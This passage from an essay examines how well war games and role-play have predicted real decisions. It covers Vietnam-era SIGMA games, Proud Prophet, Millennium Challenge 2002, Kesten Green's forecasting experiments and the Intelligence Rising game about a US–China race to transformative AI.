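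Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was at the game, writes in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the Blue team, which played the United States, included some true believers in air power. Blue's bombing did the North a lot of damage, but the North kept up its pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either widen the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. On the last day General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously accused the organisers of rigging the game. In September more senior officials played a second version, SIGMA II, which ended much the same way.

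Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, examined the whole series, which ran from 1962 to 1967, and found that bombing repeatedly led to a costly quagmire even though the scenarios, rules and players changed. In the 1962 game, the Red team explained that it had been trying to win, even if that took years, while Blue seemed to be trying only not to lose. The organisers warned more than once that American public opinion might limit what the government could do.

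The real war went much the same way. Sustained bombing of the North began in early 1965, ground troops followed, and the North didn't give in. American forces left in 1973 and Saigon fell two years later. The SIGMA reports date from 1962 and 1964, before these events, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

It is harder to say how much credit the games themselves deserve. In March 1964, a few weeks before SIGMA I-64, a working group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA had studied the same plan on paper. They concluded that bombing wouldn't make the North negotiate and that the North would respond to escalation by escalating too. Intelligence officers who broadly shared this view then sat on the SIGMA teams. With free adjudication, the game's result could simply have reflected their opinion. But the players were clearly divided, so the result wasn't just a consensus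 they had all started with. Two CIA officers who took part complained to their director that "facile assumptions" about the effects of bombing had been widespread at the games, and that participants had seriously underestimated public opinion.

Hardly anybody with the power to change policy acted on the games' results. Schneider and Ganz found that the games shook the confidence of two players, CIA director John McCone and under secretary of state George Ball. In 1964 Ball asked his superior why the government was contemplating air strikes when a recent game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But LeMay thought the games gave air power too little weight, and defence secretary Robert McNamara thought they overrated human emotions compared with calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Johnson. Ford knew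 of no effect on planning, and noted that the real bombing somewhat resembled Blue's approach in the game.

A failure to understand war games explains this at most in part. Ford counts about a dozen formal intelligence estimates on Vietnam between June 1964 and June 1965, and intelligence as a whole also had only a slight effect on policy. Senior officials had become committed to bombing and preferred their own reading of the situation. Still, free adjudication made LeMay's accusation hard to answer, because no written rule set how much bombing the North could bear.

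### Proud Prophet

Thomas Schelling wanted to simulate a superpower crisis during Kennedy's presidency, but McNamara opposed it. In 1981 Schelling proposed the idea to defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, and in 1983 several hundred people played Proud Prophet, a top-secret game of war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Frank Jones of the US Army War College pieces together its history in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. The game took twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks, and Schelling led the umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins so that their involvement wouldn't change how others played.

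The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn and then an invasion of West Germany. When NATO's air forces slowed the invasion, the Soviet side used chemical weapons on their bases. Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells once the front started to give way, and the Soviet team replied in kind. The weapons got larger with each exchange. Throughout the game, the two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Eventually Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, the last stage of NATO's doctrine, and half a billion people died in the game.

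Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, reports that Weinberger and Vessey immediately threw out many existing ideas, including launch on warning (firing missiles before the enemy's have landed), the early use of nuclear weapons, and the assumption that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. If his account is accurate, few war games have had more effect.

No war has tested whether Proud Prophet's outcome was realistic. Jones infers from the Soviet team's massive retaliation that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine. This assumes that the Soviet team understood it, but that team's members were Americans working from American experts' interpretation of Soviet war plans.

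Even if the Soviet team was inaccurate, the game still gave a decent reason to distrust the strategy, which relied on the enemy reading a limited strike as a signal to stop. According to the official report on the game, signals that one side considers simple and clear are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game". The signals failed between players who came from the same country and spoke the same language, and the strategy needed them to work between enemies in a real war.

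The evidence for all this is thin. The Pentagon has released the official report only with heavy redactions, and the released text doesn't give the findings. Jones relies mainly on Bracken's book, a magazine article, and a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game. The claim that Proud Prophet changed American nuclear strategy therefore comes largely from people who took part in it.

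### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise meant to test new ideas about fighting. One was "effects-based operations", which meant choosing each action for its effect on the enemy's whole system. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red team. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), the game was set in Iran, but the enemy government behaved more like Iraq's.

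Van Riper already distrusted the command. In an exercise the year before, the white cell had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, though Blue's commander had never known where they were. The organisers had assumed that the United States would one day have sensors good enough to find them. As War on the Rocks recounts, the command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest free play. General William Kernan, who headed the command, repeated the promise to reporters in July 2002, saying that Red had "the ability to win here".

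Early in the game, Van Riper attacked first, striking a fleet that the news site OODA Loop puts at 16 American warships and amphibious vessels. He sank so much of it that the organisers had to refloat it before continuing. After the restart, they ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars, which allowed Blue to destroy them, and not to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper told *Army Times*, in remarks reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), that the promised two-sided game "simply became a scripted exercise". His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), has a heading about limits on Red's free play that could affect how people judged the new ideas.

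*How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) sets out the organisers' defence that Van Riper won partly because the exercise had put the fleet where it would not normally have been, with most of its defences missing. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added that reviving a force destroyed at the start lets it go on producing results, when it would otherwise do nothing for the rest of the exercise.

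Pace gave a good reason to refloat the ships. An expensive exercise is meant to test several things, and an early disaster shouldn't cancel the remaining tests, as long as the final report includes it. But his reason doesn't explain why Red was ordered to leave its radars on. If the aim was to learn whether Blue could land its troops against an enemy that fought back, the order prevented that.

The complaint about the fleet's position is also reasonable, but the organisers could have addressed it by moving the ships to where they would normally be, restoring their defences and letting Van Riper attack again. The command instead restarted the game under tighter rules, and so lost the chance to find out whether the position had caused his victory.

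The United States invaded Iraq seven months after the exercise. Nothing like Van Riper's attack on the fleet happened in that war, so it didn't test the exercise's most famous result. The researcher who later got the command's report released argues that its findings foreshadowed the difficulties American forces met in Iraq and afterwards. He may be right, but "difficulties" is a broad term that would fit many games and most wars. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability* (2024), he requested the report in 2013, five agencies reviewed the request, and the Pentagon released part of the text eleven years after he asked.

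### The games that nobody remembers

Staff at Marine Corps University war-gamed a Russian invasion of Ukraine shortly before the real one began in February 2022. If Russia had not invaded, very few people would have heard of that game. War games become famous when a real war makes them interesting, so the famous cases are a biased sample.

Suppose military staffs game 100 wars that later break out, each war could go in five broadly different ways, and the games do no better than guessing. About twenty games will still match what happened. If historians write about those twenty and the other eighty remain unpublished, readers will see only successes. The real numbers are unknown, so it is hard to tell whether war games do better than guessing. SIGMA is the hardest case to explain by chance and selective publication, because several games in a row pointed in the same direction. But those games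 belonged to one series about one war, so they don't count as several independent successes.

Memory is also biased because people like stories in which an arrogant commander overrules a clever player who turns out to be right. Midway and Millennium Challenge both fit that story, which probably explains why so many retellings leave out the B-17s that missed and the fleet that was in the wrong place.

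Games that change policy are hard to score for another reason. If a game predicts that a plan will fail and the government drops the plan, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right. This happened with the Navy's dash to Manila and the nuclear strategies that Weinberger abandoned. The games whose accuracy can be checked are therefore disproportionately the ones that officials ignored, like SIGMA.

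So a war game's influence on officials is not evidence of its accuracy, or the reverse. Weinberger's reaction doesn't show that Proud Prophet was realistic, and Johnson's decision to go to war doesn't make SIGMA any less accurate. Simply listening to war games more isn't enough, because officials can't know beforehand which ones are right. McNamara and LeMay called the SIGMA games biased and turned out to be wrong about Vietnam. Van Riper said much the same about the 2001 exercise, with its 21 missiles that nobody had found, and he had a strong case. To judge whether such a complaint is valid, an official needs to see how the referees reached their rulings.

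### The state of the records

To measure how often war games are right, researchers could list them before the outcomes are known, record what each one implied, and check later. Controlled experiments on role-play, which compare players' decisions with those real people made, address part of the question. For professional games, the list would have to come from the archives, which are in poor shape.

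The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, has reviewed the Pentagon's war gaming. Its *Defense Analysis* (2023) found that the Pentagon kept information about its games in systems that didn't share data with one another. None of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for the people who design and run the games. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's ten recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*.

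The Pentagon had already tried to fix this. It had set up a digital Wargaming Repository so that the services could share what they learned, and a fund of $10 million a year for games that served senior leaders' priorities. Managers on the Joint Staff took over both in August 2017, and they write in a Modern War Institute article that those leaders soon asked what return they were getting on the money. The repository's value also depended on the quality of the games, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, senior leaders had found games with too little research, flawed designs and unsound adjudication. The article adds that hardly anyone evaluates the quality of the scenarios or the opposing players.

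The Hoover Institution has recently given historians more material by starting a digital collection of war games. By March 2026, a little over two years after the collection began, it had acquired more than 3,000 items and put perhaps 600 to 700 of them online. It had also digitised a large part of the Naval War College's gaming material from about 1885 to 1945. The organisers want researchers to be able to study war games as a large set of data instead of relying on a few good stories.

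That would make a fairer test possible. A researcher could draw games from the collection at random, have people who don't know the later history write down what each one implied, and only then compare the results with events. The sample would not favor games that a later war made famous, though it would still lack games that nobody recorded or that governments keep secret.

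## Experiments on whether role-play predicts decisions

Some war games became famous because a later war matched them, so the military record contains few misses. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, avoided this problem by having many people forecast each of a set of real conflicts and counting every wrong answer, which gives a success rate. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with Contact Energy, a power company that wanted to know how the electricity market would behave after the government split up its own generating business. Contact's executives role-played the managers of the generating companies. The result was so far from how they thought people would and should behave that they ignored it, but a manager later told Green that the role-play had foretold the future. Companies rarely talk about the role-plays that got it wrong, so the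 story proves little on its own.

### Six disguised conflicts

Green used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. In one, Dutch artists fought their government over financial support, and in another, the appliance maker Philco proposed selling through supermarkets. American football players wanted a share of the team owners' revenue, managers at British Steel disagreed about buying new plants, and nurses went on strike over pay. In the sixth, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about Panalba, one of its drugs. Participants received a description of the conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the real one.

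Green compared three ways of forecasting decisions in conflicts. In the first, 290 people read the material and picked the most likely decision, making 207 forecasts. For the second, he wrote to 558 addresses of game theorists, and 21 game theorists supplied 99 forecasts. In the third, 933 people, mostly university students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and their decisions counted as 158 forecasts.

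In the nurses' dispute, for example, management had offered the nurses a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. Players read their own role before the description of the conflict. They then put on name badges, arranged their own meetings and improvised. If they had no deal after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. In 18 of the 22 groups, the outcome matched the real settlement. Two of the groups consisted of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators, and they talked for an hour and a half without settling. When Green asked them how the dispute would have ended, both groups picked the real outcome, but by then they were using their judgement, not role-playing.

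Across the six conflicts, role-play was right an average of 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent, and unaided judgement 28 per cent. Picking at random would have scored 27 per cent.

The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came entirely from Panalba, where 84 per cent of the game theorists were right. It was also the only conflict in which they beat the role-players, who scored 76 per cent. Panalba differed from the other conflicts because only the company's board took part, so nobody played the people the board was in conflict with. Armstrong (2002) recalculated the results without Panalba in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*. Game theorists and unaided judges were then right about 28 per cent of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 61 per cent for role-players.

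### The choice of conflicts

Several commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. Green replied directly in the next study, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). Green searched earlier research for the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict, and added three new cases: an employee's dispute with a students' association about her pay grade, a 2001 takeover fight between two American telephone companies, and the 1975 quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, when both countries had massed troops on their border.

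The game theorists did better on these, with 39 per cent of their forecasts correct, but the role-players got 63 per cent right. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision in the three new conflicts and the five older ones, excluding Panalba.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
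| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Supermarket sales | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' forecasts in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries. Counting disputes is a better guide than counting the 105 role-play forecasts, because ten groups playing the same dispute from the same description aren't ten independent tests of the method.

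The averages also don't show that ten or twenty runs of a role-play are much more reliable than a single run. When Green took the most common decision among the role-play groups for each conflict, that decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The most common answer among the game theorists was right in three.

Green also checked whether the conflicts were simply hard for game theorists. Role-play cut their errors by 49 per cent in the four conflicts they found easiest and by 45 per cent in the four they found hardest, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. He concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample and that nobody can show it to be representative. He needed cases with plenty of information, and game theory may happen to handle those cases badly.

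I would put more weight on another weakness.

The study tested game theorists but may have barely tested game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that any of them had built a formal model. Five economics students rated their explanations for signs of applied game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. The results can therefore help a manager decide whom to ask, but they are little guide to what a carefully built model would have predicted.

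### Students, fixed answers and a friendly reviewer

Most of the role-players were students, some recruited in class, who had never run a steelworks or a union. Armstrong argues that this counts in favour of role-play, because players who knew little and may not have taken the exercise seriously still did best. That is a good argument for these conflicts, but it doesn't show that students can stand in for any decision-maker, since pay disputes and takeovers draw on experiences most adults have had in some form.

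The fixed list of answers is a more serious problem. Green pointed the role-players in his own sessions to the list before they started and told them they would have to match their decision to one of the options, so they knew roughly how the conflict could end. For six of the eight conflicts, the list was also compiled after the real conflict had ended. Green replies that a list is a reasonable way to set up a forecast and that experts could often supply one, though he wants more tests on unresolved conflicts.

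He also had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, so that a near miss earned some credit. Role-play averaged 6.6 out of 10, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. This addresses the complaint that right-or-wrong scoring is too crude, but the raters scored the same lists of options, so the ratings can't show how well role-players would do without a list.

Another objection, from Gary Bolton, is that designing a role-play already takes knowledge of game theory (summarised in a blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability*, 2016). The designer does have to decide who the parties are and what they can choose, but this needn't involve game theory. Green, for example, wrote the steel case from a television documentary.

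In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) answered his commentators as a group. He said their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion and invited advocates of game theory to repeat the work. Independent repetition would help, because Armstrong, the main defender of the results, was not neutral. He had supplied four of the original six conflicts and much of the data. He expected reviewers to reject the paper, so he also got the journal editor's permission to promise Green publication if Green responded reasonably to substantive objections.

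### What the interaction adds

Role-players, unlike people who only think about a conflict, take a side and have to deal with someone on the other side. In *Role Thinking*, Green tested whether imagining both sides is enough. Participants considered how each party would see the situation, without acting anything out, and made 101 forecasts about nine conflicts. According to Avin and colleagues, both experts and novices forecast very poorly this way, while people who took the roles and interacted did much better. In the Panalba role-play, nobody played the other side, yet participants were right 76 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for people who only thought about the case. The role-players still had to reach a decision with the rest of the board, so discussion within one side may account for much of the gain in accuracy.

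Other methods can achieve part of role-play's gain in accuracy. For his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) asked experts to list similar past conflicts and use them in a structured way to make forecasts. These experts were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method. This method is cheaper than assembling groups of players, but it requires similar past conflicts.

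### Adding a control group

Green's experiments compare role-play with other forecasting methods. An alternative conditions game compares two versions of the same game, such as one with the rumour about company A and one without it. In a crisis game about a new weapon, the control groups play without the weapon, which shows how often players go to war anyway.

The SIGNAL game applies this to nuclear weapons. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* explains that SIGNAL's designers wanted a game that ran on computers, drew a wider range of players than the usual experts, and could be repeated many times. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used it to study the nuclear threshold. In 210 control games, the nuclear-armed players had only high-yield weapons. In another 216 games, they also had weapons with tailored effects, which some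 strategists fear would be more tempting to use.

Nuclear use rose slightly with the tailored weapons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The result held when the researchers left out the last round, in which players no longer face consequences for their actions. One possible explanation is that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than which kind. Another is that the opponents were evenly matched, so the result might not hold for a strong state facing a weak one.

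A result like this can rule out a large effect more easily than a small one. Suppose players used nuclear weapons in half of all games. With about 210 games of each version, the difference between versions would have to be roughly 10 percentage points to be statistically significant, and with ten games of each, more than 40 points. Most professional war games are run far fewer than ten times, so even a large effect would be hard to tell from chance.

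*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. The researchers varied whether a group had a way into the enemy's systems and whether its own were vulnerable. They tested whether uncertainty about the technology makes leaders strike first or hold back, and whether confidence in it leads them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

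Groups' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons was more dangerous than fear of being hacked, which gave players no immediate reason to strike first. But vulnerability to hacking did encourage players to hand launch authority to subordinates or automate it, which raises the risk of an accident.

The 580 players made decisions in groups, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state or finance minister. At that size, 580 players would make between 97 and 145 groups. The game was also one-sided: players responded to a prepared crisis without a live enemy team. This makes groups easier to compare, since they all face the same situation, but it removes the interaction between opponents, which all of Green's role-plays except Panalba included. The game can therefore show what a cabinet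 might do at a given moment, but not how two cabinets might drive each other towards war.

### Who plays, and what they stand to lose

A control condition mainly improves internal validity, the confidence that the change in the game caused the change in the result. External validity is whether the result also holds outside the game. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that war games have an advantage in external validity, because a group arguing over a crisis resembles real decision-making more closely than many other research methods do. They also warn about recruitment, bias and how far results generalise.

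Online games can recruit thousands of people, but few of them will have advised a president. Reddie (2024) lists "elite" versus "non-elite" players among the sampling questions for this kind of research. Running the same game with both groups would show whether they behave differently. If they do, researchers have to choose between a large sample of non-elite players and a small sample of people who better represent real decision-makers.

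Realistic stakes are harder to create. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks of nuclear conflict* (2019), Reddie says that people who fill in a survey have "no skin in the game", while players with conditions for winning are more likely to show how they would really respond. He is probably right that games are better than surveys in this respect. But a player who loses a city loses only points, and may still get a score that makes the loss worthwhile, which a real leader doesn't.

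Players also feel some pressure to act, since they have set aside an afternoon for the game and may not want to spend it waiting for more information. If this pressure is the same in both versions of a game, the difference between them can still be informative, even though both rates of nuclear use are too high. But if the pressure is so strong that nearly every group escalates with or without the new weapon, the comparison reveals little about the weapon's effect.

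### Carrying the results over to AI

Avin and colleagues cite Green's line of research as evidence that role-play can beat unaided judgement "in certain situations", and recommend the method for exploring the future of AI. Armstrong had made a similar leap in Knowledge at Wharton, where he used results from labour, commercial and civil disputes to recommend role-play in the war on terrorism. The argument for AI needs four premises:

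1. In past conflicts, role-players matched real decisions more often than people who only thought about them.
2. They did so because they interacted.
3. Companies and governments developing AI will interact in a similar way.
4. The players' briefings describe those actors and their situation accurately enough.

The evidence that role-play improves forecasts of past conflicts is decent, though it covers few conflicts and comes mostly from two collaborators. Interaction between the role-players plausibly explains the improvement, since imagining the roles without acting them out worked so badly, but Panalba suggests that the interaction needn't be between opponents.

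The similarity between those conflicts and AI development is more doubtful, although a government bargaining with an AI company over safety tests is a bit like a pay dispute. Green's role-plays usually lasted an hour or less and ended with one decision, while the early AI games of Avin and colleagues ran for four to eight turns, each covering a year or two. If players got each turn's main decision right 62 per cent of the time, and the turns were independent, they would get four in a row right about 15 per cent of the time and eight in a row about 2 per cent. Green's groups also stopped as soon as they had decided, so nobody had to work out what the decision led to. His results therefore provide no evidence that the adjudication longer games depend on is reliable.

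The weakest premise is that the briefings are accurate. The nurses' chief negotiator read Green's description and called it fair and accurate. In the dispute over the employee's pay grade, the three main participants commented on drafts and suggested decisions that might have been made. Everyone knew who the parties were and what a strike, a steel plant or a dam could do. Nobody can check a briefing this way when it describes a company that builds AGI in 2035. Avin and colleagues say it is still unclear even which organisations will matter, and many of their players had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory cares about or can do.

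Better briefing sheets can help someone play the head of a laboratory, but they help much less if a player has to represent an advanced AI system. In a commentary on Green's study, summarised in the 2016 blog post, George Wright suggested that role-play works by making people's own experience of conflict relevant. A student can draw on that experience when playing an angry nurse, but has no comparable experience of being an AI system.

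The evidence therefore applies best to disputes between people over AI systems that already exist. Researchers could test whether role-play predicts decisions in such disputes by describing a current one between a government and an AI company, having twenty groups play it before anyone knows the outcome, and later scoring the groups' decisions against what happened.

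## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of a race between states and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams run governments and technology companies while AI advances towards systems that could change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. A game takes about four and a half hours, far longer than Green's role-plays, and players' decisions have consequences in later turns.

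### From free-form role-play to fixed rules

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tested a first version of the game with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. This version had hardly any rules. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) says the game came directly out of his work on ways to study the future of AI, which had identified good role-play as an important tool.

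Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise over the next two years, in more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people each. In the free-form games, players could attempt anything, and the facilitators asked them to be realistic but not timid. About one action in ten was supposed to be one that the player thought the real actor had only a 10 per cent chance of taking. Avin and colleagues describe a game in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a basic income that helped keep most people content, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Someone had also built AGI, and among the sources who confirmed this, confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

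Players enjoyed these games, but the stories had so little in common that the designers found it hard to see patterns in them. At a five-day workshop in 2019, they wrote a structured version with fixed teams and rules. They held a second workshop in February 2020, then moved the game online because of the pandemic and began testing it that April on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. In-person games resumed in 2022. In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI systems.

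### The rules

Two of the four teams are states, the United States and China. The other two are companies, usually Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once.

Each team chooses two policy actions per turn and describes them in its own words. An action can be anything from a tax on technology companies to a naval blockade. The limit of two is meant to make players decide what deserves their leaders' attention. Each team also divides its AI researchers among projects. A team can keep its policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator then tells that team the result in private.

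A "technology tree" shows which research a team must finish before it can start the next project, and which products each advance makes possible. In the 2019 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it put into a project. The number of projects overwhelmed some players, who picked at random. The online version has a simpler tree with two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which is either an AGI that pursues goals or a collection of specialised AI services that together can do comparable work.

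Each team has four numbers: soft power (influence), hard power (military strength), cyber power and budget. The facilitator uses these to decide the results of policy actions, which in turn change the numbers. The teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. New AI products create "concerns", such as mass unemployment, which lower stability unless somebody deals with them.

The online version also gives each team victory conditions and adds ways for everyone to lose. Accumulating any of the three kinds of power can help a state win. A team that deploys radically transformative AI has to pass a safety check, decided by dice. If it fails, the outcome is generally bad for the whole world.

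### One turn

In the following turn the numbers and the combination of moves are invented, but most of the moves resemble ones that players have made. Alphabet and Tencent have both reached level 2 in the language lane, and stability is at 6. During the negotiations the Americans ask Alphabet for autonomous weapons, and Alphabet says it will think about it. The Chinese government and Tencent spend the whole time at the same table. The teams then commit to these moves:

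| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More visas for AI researchers; a campaign against disinformation | One unit on autonomous weapons |
| China | A secret cyber operation against Alphabet; money for chip factories | One unit on finding software vulnerabilities |
| Alphabet | A recruitment drive in Europe; a public pledge to put safety first | Four units, in secret, on reaching level 3 |
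| Tencent | University scholarships; an offer to share safety research | Two units on safety, one on products |

Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. Alphabet rolls four dice, which gives it a 52 per cent chance of success, compared with 17 per cent for one die. It rolls a six and reaches level 3. Tencent's new office software puts clerks out of work, which creates a concern and lowers stability to 5.

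China has more cyber power than Alphabet, and after a roll the facilitator rules that its operation succeeds. But Alphabet made its breakthrough in the same two years as the theft, so the facilitator must also decide whether China stole the level 3 research or only the older work. If China has level 3, the race is even again and Alphabet doesn't know it. Otherwise, Alphabet keeps a lead that could decide the game. The facilitator's decision, made after the players have finished choosing, may matter more than any choice they made.

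### What three facilitators remembered

In a 2025 study in the journal *Futures*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Five games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI risk or work on it. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. These groups included seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, four AI companies and two insurers. In at least ten of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

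The study relies mostly on what its three facilitators remembered. Avin had run 20 of the games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, some of them jointly. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and ranking how strongly eleven themes had featured, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the one author who hadn't facilitated, gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. For about a quarter of the games, they could also consult a report written for the client. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers should know about AI, what kept happening in the game, and how running it had changed their own views. The three met and grouped their answers on an online whiteboard, sorting what kept happening into twelve clusters.

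The facilitators sensibly wrote their lists separately, which kept the most confident of them from setting the agenda. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, as the study acknowledges, so three matching memories aren't three independent observations. People also remember a simulated nuclear war better than an uneventful negotiation. The study rarely gives frequencies more precise than "quite a few games". The theme rankings on the 17 forms could have provided rough figures for part of the sample, but the study used the forms only to refresh memories.

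### Slow governments and stolen research

In most games, AI companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Government players were still dealing with problems caused by the last generation of products when the next was on its way. In one typical course of play, stability fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Most of this comes from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early. A government also gets only two policy actions in two years, and the American players sometimes use one of them on winning the next election, which leaves one for everything else. The players' choices also contributed, since some government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were automating jobs on a large scale. But a real government can do more than two things in two years,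 so the game is weak evidence that real governments will be too slow.

It is harder to tell why espionage was so common. Facilitators saw teams steal model weights or research secrets very often, and late in the game cyber power was often decisive. In a surprising number of games, one side led in AI and the other in hacking. The rules encourage hacking, because cyber power is one of the few numbers on a team's sheet, the technology tree includes an autonomous cyber weapon, and secret moves make theft easy to attempt.

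However, players also resorted to espionage in the free-form games, where they had no cyber score to spend, so they would probably think of stealing AI research under most rules. The rules and the facilitator determine how much they gain from it. In some games, a team stole the leader's research in the final turn and could deploy its own system before the game ended. A real thief would also need the computers and staff to run what it had stolen, and getting them could take a while. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard theft as one of the most likely triggers of war late in an AI race, but that view depends heavily on the thief catching up at once. A designer could test it by making stolen research usable only after a full turn and seeing whether the wars still happen.

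### National blocs

American companies usually sided with the American government, and Chinese companies with the Chinese government. The Chinese government and company players often sat together and planned their actions jointly, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to merge.

No rule requires this, so it is more likely than most of the patterns to have come from the players. Other alliances were possible, since Avin and colleagues saw stable coalitions in the earlier games between governments and even between the heads of rival AI laboratories. Still, the pairs are an easy choice in a game with two countries and one company from each. Adding a European government or a second American company would show how much the line-up matters, and some versions of the game have had two American companies.

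The players' ideas about China also affect this result. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and the facilitators noticed that they were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. They generally played China as a steady, rational state that took AI safety at least as seriously as the United States did. Chinese companies were generally played as loyal to the state, while American companies went behind their government's back much more often. These choices reflect how educated Westerners interested in AI imagine China. Officials or executives from China might play the same roles differently, and the study calls for games in other parts of the world.

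### Ties and attacks at the end

Two or more teams often built radically transformative AI in the final turn. Each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and if any system was unsafe, the story ended badly.

The length of a turn explains some of these ties. Suppose two companies would finish eight months apart. With two-year turns, they have a two-in-three chance of finishing in the same turn, in which case the facilitator resolves their moves together as if they had finished simultaneously. With six-month turns, they would always finish in different turns. Sometimes the facilitator also announced the decisive breakthrough as an independent discovery, which let everyone use it.

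These endings are more dangerous because of how the dice work. If each system has a 75 per cent chance of being safe, one deployment ends well 75 per cent of the time, two end well 56 per cent of the time, and three 42 per cent. Several advanced AI systems may be riskier than one, but this is built into the rules, so the game's results are not evidence for it.

In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader. Some attacks were cyber operations to halt the leader's research, while others involved troops, autonomous weapons and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly because of competition for computer chips, and seized the island's chip factories. The seizures slowed Western companies but didn't stop them.

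The facilitators say that a state may see an attack as self-defence if it expects its rival's AI to dominate the world forever. That motive is plausible and would exist outside the game too. But the rules also reward a last-minute attack. The facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and a player who starts a war at the end never has to govern the country afterwards. Leaving out the last round, as the researchers did with the SIGNAL game, wouldn't work here because most of the attacks come at the end. Facilitators could instead hide which turn is the last, or let a state win by keeping its independence even if its rival builds the AI first. If players still attacked, fear of domination would be a much better explanation.

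### Agreements, mergers and a choice that nobody made

Cooperation was rare, and a government usually imposed it by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Chinese teams nationalised companies more easily, which often gave them an advantage.

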